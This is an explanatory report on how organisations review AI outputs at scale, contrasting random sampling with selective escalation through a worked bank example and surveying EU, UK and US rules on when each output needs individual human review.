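# Human oversight of AI outputs at enterprise scale: sampled review, selective escalation and the status of unreviewed outputs

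## What sampled review and selective escalation are

Human oversight of AI outputs means checking what an AI system produces, such as letters, summaries or decisions on applications, and stopping or correcting outputs that are wrong. An organisation can have a person read every output when there are a few hundred a week, but usually not when there are a hundred thousand a month. At that volume, people read some of the outputs and the rest go out unread.

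Organizations choose which AI outputs to review in two main ways. In sampled review, people check a random sample of outputs to estimate the error rate across all of them. In selective escalation, a rule or score sends a person the outputs that look more likely to be wrong, or more harmful if wrong. A scheme can use both, but treating the results of one as if they came from the other causes many problems.

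Either way, the organisation has to define in writing, before review starts, what counts as a material error. A material error is a fault serious enough that the organisation should not have issued the output. For a bank, this would normally include a wrong fee but not a clumsy sentence.

### A bank's replies to its customers

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer general queries, such as how to order a new card, what a foreign transfer costs, or how long a customer has to dispute a payment. The model writes 100,000 replies a month, and 1,000 of them contain a material error. Reviewing a reply takes 5 minutes and costs $4. Reviewers detect 80% of the material errors in the replies they see, which is their catch rate.

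The bank also uses a flag, an automatic rule that picks out 5,000 replies a month for review. These flagged replies contain 600 of the 1,000 errors, so flag recall (the share of all material errors that are in flagged outputs) is 60%. The bank holds each flagged reply until a reviewer has read it, so an error the reviewer catches never reaches the customer. An escaped error is one that takes effect because nobody reviewed the output or the reviewer missed the error.

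A separate stream is smaller, but its decisions are more consequential. Each month an AI system makes 2,000 decisions to grant or refuse hardship relief, such as a pause in loan payments for someone who has lost a job.

All of these figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A real bank would not know that its replies contained 1,000 errors. It would have to estimate the total from complaints, flags and the errors its reviewers found. Fixing the true number in advance makes it possible to see how far off such an estimate is.

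### How full review gives way

Reading all of the bank's replies would take more than 8,000 hours a month. Most firms that have more outputs than they can read probably started with a volume their reviewers could handle, which then grew.

In an opinion piece for Insurance Thought Leadership, *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose workflow goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 with AI, while its review team stays the same size. The insurer starts by reviewing a 10% sample, then drops to 5% as volume keeps rising. The numbers are illustrative, but a fixed headcount alone can produce this decline as volume grows. A team that can read 1,000 outputs a week covers all of them at a volume of 1,000, 20% at 5,000, 10% at 10,000 and 5% at 20,000, even if nobody has decided that 5% is enough.

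The further step, from 5% to exceptions only, has a different cause. Reviewers find a material error in roughly one in eight of the bank's flagged replies, but in only one in a hundred of the replies they read at random. To a manager who is short of staff, random review looks like wasted hours and is the obvious thing to cut. Going from 10% to 5% makes the estimate of the error rate less precise, but dropping random review leaves no estimate at all, because no one reads the replies that the rule didn't flag.

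The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many outputs reviewers read, and much less on what share of the total they make up, so a falling percentage is not a fault in itself. There is also no official percentage that firms must meet. In his article for Insurance Thought Leadership, Arthurs objects that no one at the insurer decided that most of its decisions should pass without scrutiny, even though it can point to a documented human-review process at every stage. In his phrase, it has delegated them "by accident". He wants a firm that cuts review to be able to show the evidence that justified the cut, and to name in advance the events that would lead it to increase review again, such as a new model version, a jump in complaints or a new product.

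Such a record can be short. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose a short template for documenting any method of supervision, with entries for its timing, the risks it addresses, what the human does, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail, and when someone will reassess it. For a cut in the review sample from 10% to 5%, the entry on working conditions would be the hardest to fill in, because the firm would have to write down why it believes the error rate is low enough and how it would notice if that changed.

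### Approving, sampling and escalating

A person who reads a reply on a screen and marks it right or wrong may be doing any of three jobs. The jobs differ in how the reply reached the reviewer, whether it has already been sent, and what the bank does with the finding.

In approval, a person reviews each output before it takes effect and can stop it. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published draft sound practices on AI for consultation. The FSB's example of full approval is a health insurance claim, where accuracy may matter more than speed. Only approval puts a person between each output and the person it affects, but it is the hardest form of oversight to scale. It works only if the approver pays attention and has the power to refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which the human's task is to confirm a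 decision that the computer has in effect already made, which they regard as a veneer of oversight on an automated process.

Sampled review is used for measurement. Reviewers read replies chosen at random, so their findings also apply, within a margin of error, to the replies they did not read. The most important figure is usually the upper bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level (here 95%, one-sided). Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend that people regularly review a representative sample regardless of the scores from automated checks, because this is how a firm finds kinds of failure that its checks do not yet cover.

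Sampling corrects few errors, though. A random 1,000 of the bank's replies would contain about 10 of the month's 1,000 errors, and the other 990 would stand even if the reviewers missed nothing. The sample also has to be random. The FSB lists periodic spot-checks of generative AI outputs among the steps that financial institutions take, but a supervisor who reads only the first twenty replies on Monday morning learns little about the month as a whole.

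Selective escalation is meant to find and correct errors, and it finds far more of them than random sampling does. The bank's 5,000 flagged replies contain 600 material errors, while 5,000 random ones would contain about 50. However, the flagged replies are deliberately unrepresentative. Material errors affect 12% of them and 1% of all replies, so a bank that reported the flagged figure as its overall error rate would overstate it twelvefold. It would be a worse mistake to correct the errors found in the flagged replies and conclude that the rest are fine, because reviewing only flagged replies provides no evidence about the others.

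Escalation also catches only the cases its rule can recognise. One of the FSB's examples comes close to the bank's case. A chatbot handles routine customer queries, and human agents step in only when sentiment analysis detects frustration or when there are more requests than the AI can handle. Shankar S, a governance adviser, objects in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, that the system under oversight produces the trigger itself, so a system that is confidently wrong will not trigger a review. The objection seems right for this example, because a customer who gets a courteous but wrong answer about a fee has no reason to be frustrated until the charge arrives.

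Badagi and colleagues list routing low-confidence outputs to a person and reviewing a representative sample as separate parts of one strategy. A firm can use the same staff for both, and the same reply may be selected by both. The record has to show which route brought each reply to the reviewer, or nobody can compute an error rate from it afterwards. Whatever the reason for a review, reviewers can miss errors. If they catch 80% of material errors, they miss one in five of those in the replies they review.

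### Before and after an output takes effect

A reply takes effect when the customer receives it and can act on it. Review can prevent harm before that point, but afterwards it can only repair the harm or help the bank learn for next time.

Manheim and Homewood draw roughly this distinction. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact or at the level of policy to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. Oversight can also trigger control, as when an alarm prompts a person to stop something. The bank's flag works this way, since it holds a reply until someone has read it.

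Correcting an error later is sometimes enough. For example, a bank catches some fraudulent payments as they happen and others later, but still in time to reverse them. Later correction works only if someone detects the error, does so soon enough, and can undo it at a tolerable cost. Otherwise, review after the event does little for the person affected. A second message can fix a reply that gave the wrong branch hours, but it can't undo the harm from a wrong deadline for disputing a payment once the real deadline has passed. A customer wrongly refused hardship relief may have missed two loan payments before anyone reviews the file.

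### Levels of human involvement

The common labels for these arrangements are "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop". Usage varies, so the table below uses the four levels distinguished in the *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The toolkit was written for capital markets, not for a bank's customer-service desk. The middle column follows the wording in a law-firm bulletin on Mondaq, and the right-hand column applies each level to the bank.

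| Level | What happens to an output | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | The AI system cannot act alone; a person uses its output or ignores it, at their discretion | Staff write the replies and consult the model's draft if they like |
| Human-in-the-loop | The system acts on an output only if a human approves | A reviewer releases each reply |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts unless a human disapproves | Replies wait ten minutes in a queue that a reviewer watches, then go out |
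| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts without human involvement | Replies go straight to the customer |

The FSB uses "human-on-the-loop" more loosely, for human intervention that happens periodically or only where necessary, and it puts the chatbot with the frustration alarm in this category. On a literal reading of IOSCO's levels, most of that chatbot's replies would sit one level lower, because nobody can disapprove of a reply they don't see before it goes out.

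The two usages diverge because a level of oversight properly applies to an output, not to a system. At the bank, the 5,000 flagged replies are in the loop because each waits for a reviewer, while the 95,000 unflagged replies are out of it. If the bank samples some of the unflagged replies after sending them, it gains a measurement, but those replies still went out without human involvement. A single label for the whole deployment hides this difference.

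Labels also depend on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality control at the end. Managers can document the same process as two parts, an automated line and a separate check on it, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood conclude that naming a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that the organisation must justify why its method is sufficient given the particular risks.

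### Three meanings of "compliant"

A manager who reports that the month's outputs were compliant may mean that their content broke no rule. For example, a bank's reply to a question about fees would be compliant in this sense if it stated the right fee and promised nothing that the bank does not offer. Compliance in this sense does not depend on whether anyone read the reply.

The manager may instead mean that a required review took place. Some laws impose a per-output duty, which the firm must meet separately for each decision or document. The hardship decisions are the most likely to carry such a duty, because how data-protection law applies can depend on meaningful human involvement, which means that a person with the authority and information to change the decision really took part in it.

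"Compliant" may also describe the firm, meaning that its supervision is adequate. This sense applies to a process duty, which is a legal duty to run an adequate system of supervision. A regulator judges whether a firm has met that duty by looking at the system as a whole. In Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives of the Bank of England and IOSCO emphasize this sense and call human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI.

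None of these findings implies another. A reviewer can approve a reply that quotes the wrong fee. A refusal of relief can be entirely correct even though no person took part in it as the law required. Some errors will get through even under sound supervision, and a firm with almost no supervision can go a month without errors by luck.

Shankar S distinguishes governance that a firm has approved and documented from governance that it can show operated when a particular decision was made, a distinction that applies to both of the last two senses. A policy requiring review of every hardship refusal is the first kind, while a record of who read the file, what information they had and whether they ever changed an outcome comes much closer to the second.

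Sampled review produces good evidence about the content of outputs, including those nobody read, and some evidence about supervision. However, reviewing a sample does not count as reviewing the remaining outputs. If the law requires a person to take part in each of the 2,000 hardship decisions, an error-free sample of 200 still leaves 1,800 decisions in breach, however accurate they are.

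## Identifying the outputs that a person must review one by one

The law does not require a person to review most AI outputs individually. For example, neither data-protection law nor the EU's AI Act requires a bank to have someone read an AI reply about ordering a new card before it is sent. The duties that do exist are in unrelated laws, and a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some of them. The rules on court filings, for instance, long predate AI-written briefs but still apply to a lawyer who files one.

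Several kinds of legal rule apply to each output individually. Some cover decisions about a person, such as refusing a loan or closing an account. Others cover documents that someone signs or answers for. Still others only offer an exemption, for example from a duty to label AI-written text, to those who have had the text reviewed.

When it is unclear whether a duty applies to the process or to each output, a firm can test this by asking how it would answer one customer's complaint about one output. If it could defend itself with evidence about its system as a whole, such as a low error rate and trained staff, the duty is probably a process duty. If its only good answer would be an account of what somebody did with that customer's file, the duty is per-output.

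### Decisions about people in the EU

Most firms will first encounter a duty to review outputs one by one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right covers decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, such as how reliably they will repay a debt.

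A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To base the decision on health data or other sensitive categories of data, the firm needs explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

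In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, although the article reads like a right that someone has to invoke. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

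The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

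Under *SCHUFA*, having a person review the model's output may not be enough to take a decision out of Article 22. If the reviewer nearly always follows the score, a court may treat the score itself as the decision. It is less certain how far this applies within a single firm, because the case concerned two companies, and the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller when one bank runs the model, holds the data and employs the reviewer.

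The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the single-firm situation in April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had taken part in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown their part to be more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the employees' knowledge and qualifications. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 of the GDPR to fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, which most managers would probably describe as inputs to a decision. A firm that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it with more than the name of a team in an organisation chart.

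Uber's later fine is larger but less instructive about how much human involvement is enough. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company EUR 824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The finding rests on the complete absence of human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling.

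The case may have involved few people. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, Uber objected that it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, and denied that it ever automated permanent deactivations. The case also covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Still, a manager watching a monthly error rate would hardly have noticed those 126 deactivations, whereas a duty to review each output applies however few there are.

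### Decisions about people in the UK

The UK had the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Most of the Act's data-protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Article 22B restricts some of these decisions, Article 22C sets out safeguards for the people affected, and Article 22D lets ministers refine the rules by regulation, for example by specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

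The reform reversed the starting point. In the EU a significant decision taken without a person is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK it is lawful with safeguards unless a restriction applies. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The page that covers their scope, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, describes two restrictions:

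- A firm may not base a solely automated significant decision, even partly, on special category data, such as information about health, without meeting an extra condition. The person must have given explicit consent, or the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law and also meet a condition of substantial public interest.
- A firm may not take such a decision on the legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for using personal data.

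So in both systems, a decision that fails the test of meaningful human involvement falls under the rules on solely automated decisions, whose requirements depend on the country. Failing the test does not by itself make the decision unlawful.

This applies only if the output is a decision. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A system makes a decision when it weighs someone's letting history and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease, but it only applies a human's rule when it rejects a type of payment card that the business chose in advance not to accept. The ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as significant, and says that freezing a bank account can be. It regards film recommendations as much less likely to be significant.

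By this measure, most of the bank's 100,000 replies fall outside the rules, because telling a customer what a foreign transfer costs decides nothing about that customer. Some replies could fall within them. A model that states the deadline for disputing a payment is giving information, but if it can also see the customer's account and replies that the customer's claim is too late, it has reached a conclusion that bears on the customer's rights, and the customer may give up because of it. A bank that connects its reply system to customer records should look for such replies and send them to a person, even if they are correct.

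Article 22A's definition of a significant decision, as the ICO quotes it, isn't limited to decisions with an adverse effect, so granting someone relief can be a significant decision too. The parallel rule for law enforcement, section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only adverse decisions.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO gives five non-exhaustive criteria for the person involved. The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO adds that the firm should record how the person was involved.

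The draft is stricter about timing, using "must" instead of "should". A person must be involved before the firm applies the decision to the individual, while it can still be changed. Designing the system doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone's case arises, and neither does entering data for the system to process. In the ICO's modest example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

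The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria every time. It states that ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because some decisions will go unchecked and therefore have no meaningful human involvement.

A firm that samples outputs at random by a documented method, rather than ad hoc, gets a better estimate of its error rate, but it doesn't meet the ICO's objection, which concerns the decisions nobody checked. A 5% sample leaves 95% of decisions unchecked, however well it is drawn. The same reasoning applies to selective escalation. If a person properly reviews the flagged decisions before they take effect, those decisions can have meaningful human involvement, but the unflagged ones still have none. Having someone watch a queue, with ten minutes to object before each decision goes out, also looks doubtful, because that person could let decisions through without reviewing them.

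The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and according to Mondaq the ICO had indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer. No final version appears to have come out by mid-November. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. A law-firm note of 18 November, A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026), still treats the code as work in progress.

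It is therefore unclear whether the sentence on spot-checking will survive, but the ICO's publications since then support it. In October 2026 the ICO called for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's position that firms must assess the whole chain of steps, and that a single human intervention in an otherwise automated process may not be enough. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) describes an ICO report indicating that meaningful oversight requires more than reviewing results afterwards. This is weaker support because the report is about advertising campaigns.

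Firms often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its key finding, that many employers that automate recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* notes that many of them had described their tools as support for human decisions. Thirty employers are too few to give a rate for the whole economy, but the finding is a good reason to check what reviewers do before relying on their label in the process map.

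### Decisions that the law reserves for particular people

Under data-protection law, a firm can choose whether to involve a person, but the choice has consequences. A few other rules give firms much less choice.

The AI Act has one clear case, which is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Most of the Act's Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, concerns whether people can supervise a system properly, which is closer to a process duty. But under paragraph 5, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU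 or national law, and many of these systems are probably used in those fields.

The two-person rule applies when the operator acts on a match. If a system produces 500 matches and the operator acts on 20, only those 20 need double confirmation. Under other per-output duties too, a firm can sometimes reduce the number of reviews it must do by acting on fewer outputs. The AI Act's amended timetable postpones this group of high-risk duties to December 2027.

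California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, the state's Health and Safety Code has prohibited health plans from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Unlike the UK rules, the code does not let a plan automate these decisions by adopting other safeguards.

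California's privacy regulations on automated decisions work more like the GDPR. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no person meets that standard, the business must give notice and, in most cases, let people opt out. It can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Much of a bank's customer data falls outside these regulations because the underlying California act exempts data covered by federal financial-privacy law.

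Online platforms have a duty to involve a person in each decision at the complaint stage. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but if the user files an internal complaint, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide it "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The ban on solely automated decisions makes it hard to argue that staff can just supervise an automated process, even though "supervision" is a looser word than "review", because a complaint that no person looked at closely resembles one decided solely by automated means. The number of decisions that need a person therefore depends on the number of complaints, which is normally far smaller than the number of removals.

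### Documents that someone answers for

Lawyers' duties to courts are older than any of these rules and don't depend on a definition of automation. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney to sign every written motion and similar paper. An attorney who presents one to the court certifies that its legal and factual contentions have proper support, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

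In June 2025, the High Court in England applied the same idea to AI in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a second case heard with it. The court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In the second case, a solicitor had put forward 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. He had relied on his client's research, which the court did not accept as an excuse.

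The amount of checking can vary with the circumstances, and a junior colleague can do much of it, but the duty to check applies to each filing. Suppose a law firm produces 400 AI-assisted filings a month, checks the citations in 40 of them and finds no errors. The firm has learned something useful about its drafting tool. But if one of the other 360 filings contains an invented case, the lawyer who signed it can't use those 40 checks to show that the duty was met.

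The same test works for any document that a named person has to sign or certify, and the answer depends on what the signer is asserting. If the signer is vouching for the contents of the document, that document has to be checked, and sampling others is no substitute. A signer who asserts that the organisation maintains adequate controls is answering for a process rather than for a particular document.

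### Text that escapes a label only if someone reviewed it

The third kind of rule is the easiest to overlook, because a firm can skip the review and still comply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

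Section 6.2.3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) defines human review as the deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must include at least checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority, in practice, to approve, alter or reject the substance. The Commission rules out spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and cursory approval. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption lapses.

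The section doesn't mention sampling. The best argument for allowing it would start from the word "or". A publisher might argue that it exercises editorial control over AI-written articles by setting standards, reading some of the articles and keeping the power to withdraw any of them, much as newspaper editors control what their papers print without reading every line.

That argument probably fails, because the Commission lists both an editorial policy and a cursory approval among the things that do not count. Nobody has deliberately examined or fact-checked an article outside the sample, so the safer reading is that sampling exempts only the sampled articles from the label. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the exemption more broadly.

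Labelling takes little effort, however. A publisher with 1,000 AI-written articles a month can label all of them and review 50 to measure quality. Article 50(4) then requires individual review only for articles the publisher wants to publish without the label.

The labelling requirement doesn't cover the bank's replies to customers, because the European Commission does not regard private correspondence as published text. The requirement might cover the bank's investor reports, because the Commission lists AI-manipulated corporate reports with investor information on a listed company's website among the texts that need a label unless someone has reviewed them.

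### The bank's hardship decisions

The bank makes 2,000 hardship decisions about customers each month. Each decision draws on an evaluation of the customer's circumstances, and a pause in loan payments can determine whether someone keeps up with the rent, so these decisions are almost certainly significant in both the EU and the UK. The bank has three broad options.

| What the bank does | Under the UK GDPR | Under the EU GDPR |
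|---|---|---|
| A person reviews 5% before they take effect | The other 1,900 decisions are solely automated and need the safeguards | The other 1,900 are unlawful unless an exception applies |
| A person reviews all 2,000 before they take effect | The rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, if the involvement is meaningful | The same, though the bank is exposed if reviewers nearly always follow the system |
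| No routine review; the bank provides safeguards | Lawful, unless a restriction applies | Lawful only within an exception, and with safeguards |

Reviewing 5% is the weakest choice legally. The bank pays for 100 reviews a month and still has to build all the safeguards for the other 1,900 customers. If reviewers read the 100 files only after the decisions have taken effect, those 100 decisions also lack meaningful human involvement.

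Reviewing all 2,000 is feasible. If each file takes 15 minutes, the work takes 500 hours a month, or three to four full-time staff. Reviewers need to see the customer's application as well as the system's recommendation, and they need the authority to grant relief that the system would refuse. The bank should record what each reviewer looked at and whether they changed the outcome. Otherwise, like Uber before the Amsterdam court, it would be claiming that people took part without being able to show how.

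If the bank accepts that the decisions are solely automated, it must provide the four safeguards in Article 22C, which the ICO describes in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another page of the draft guidance. The bank must give each customer information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The information must concern that customer's own case, so a general privacy notice isn't enough. The ICO expects the explanation to cover the factors that contributed to the decision and any use of profiling.

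Human intervention here means that someone who can change the decision reviews it afterwards, at the customer's request. The ICO says that spot-checking doesn't satisfy this safeguard either, because the customer doesn't initiate it. If 5% of customers ask for a person, staff will review 100 files a month, as many as under the 5% sample. But these files belong to people who think something went wrong, and each customer has a right to a response without undue delay and within one month. The bank can take up to two further months for complex or multiple requests. A month is a long time for someone about to miss a loan payment, so the bank would do well to set a much shorter limit.

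Health information is the main obstacle to this option. People who ask for hardship relief often explain that they are ill. If the system bases its decision even partly on that information, the UK's restriction on special category data applies, and the EU has a similar one. The bank could send every application that mentions health to a person, but each one it failed to flag could result in an unlawful decision, however sensible the outcome. The bank could instead ask for explicit consent, but a customer in financial trouble can hardly refuse freely unless a human decision is available on the same terms and without a longer wait.

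In the EU the bank would also need an exception for the decisions that involve no health data. The obvious one is that automation is necessary for the loan contract, but this is hard to argue when four people could do the work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on this exception even if a human could have made the decision. If that wording becomes law, the third option will be much easier to defend.

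Many banks would want the system to grant relief in plain cases and a person to decide every application the system would refuse. This assigns reviewers to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. In the UK, the automatic grants would still be significant decisions and need the safeguards. A customer who asked for six months of relief and was automatically granted two, for example, would have good reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

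## Identifying where supervision of the whole process may be enough

The bank can decide for itself how many of its general replies to check, but it still has to supervise the system that writes them.

Few rules describe adequate supervision of AI outputs in any detail. The clearest permission to review only some outputs comes from US securities rules that are much older than generative AI. The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret, and its duties on this point do not apply yet. Regulators of banks, medicines and personal data have mostly issued guidance and drafts.

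### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, medicine and credit scoring. The bank's replies to general queries almost certainly fall outside this class, but its hardship system may not, because judging whether a customer can afford a loan payment is close to judging creditworthiness.

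Adding a reviewer would not take the hardship system out of the class. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, and Data Protection Report (2026) quotes its view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow tasks, such as preparing material for a human assessment, but not if they profile people.

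Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

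- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop.

None of these paragraphs sets a number or share of outputs that a person must look at, and none defines "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could test whether oversight is effective. The auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained, or run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while and the auditor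 measures whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

A checklist takes little effort, but a firm could pass it even if its reviewers miss every error. Experiments test whether oversight works, but they take expertise and time, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a firm constructs afterwards.

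### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text as it stood before the Act was amended in July 2026. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under paragraph 3, the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

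The vendor's instructions can limit this freedom. If they tell the user to validate every output, a bank that validates 5% is not following them, however low its error rate. Anyone designing a sampling scheme for a high-risk system should therefore read the instructions first and, if they require more review than their organisation can do, negotiate over them before signing the contract.

A bank that builds its own system can't defer to a vendor on oversight. According to Data Protection Report, a firm can also become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. If the bank used a general-purpose language model for hardship decisions and the system counted as high-risk, it would have to identify and justify suitable oversight measures itself.

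Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use of the system. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

Financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. They must still assign competent overseers, and this concession is no reason for them to stop sampling unflagged decisions.

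### Does Article 14 permit sampling?

There is a good argument that supervising the whole process can satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Oversight has to be commensurate with the risks, and that requirement would mean little if every high-risk system needed a person to check every output. Article 14(5) also expressly requires such a check for biometric matches, which suggests that the legislators did not intend to require it for every system.

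The legislative history supports the same conclusion. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed, among possible oversight measures, letting an output take effect only after a human had validated it. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, note that the legislative text omits this measure and conclude that prior validation does not seem necessary. They consider it an open question whether oversight must happen in real time. They were writing in April 2024 about a provisional version, but the passages they rely on differ little from the final ones.

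The argument against sampling starts from the power to override an output "in any particular situation". A person can hardly override a decision that nobody has brought to their attention. On this reading, someone must have a real opportunity to intervene on each output.

*Human oversight guideline* (2025), the non-binding guide to Article 14 from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, states that in high-risk uses a person usually needs to validate each action, even if there are many of them. It does not particularly recommend oversight after the event, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, which is uncomfortably close to the bank's hardship decisions, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive and a public official examines the applications one by one.

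Griesel and Matschak also partly support the strict view. Because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, they expect its demands on human oversight to be high in general. Proportionality gives firms some choice, but perhaps less than those with a large backlog would like.

The permissive reading fits the wording better. A power to override an output does not oblige anyone to read it, and an output can be reversed only after it has taken effect. However, a power that overseers can use only on the few outputs they happen to see would protect few people. A firm that samples can meet this objection by ensuring that any decision can reach someone able to change it while a change would still help, for example through a customer complaint or a rule that flags the case.

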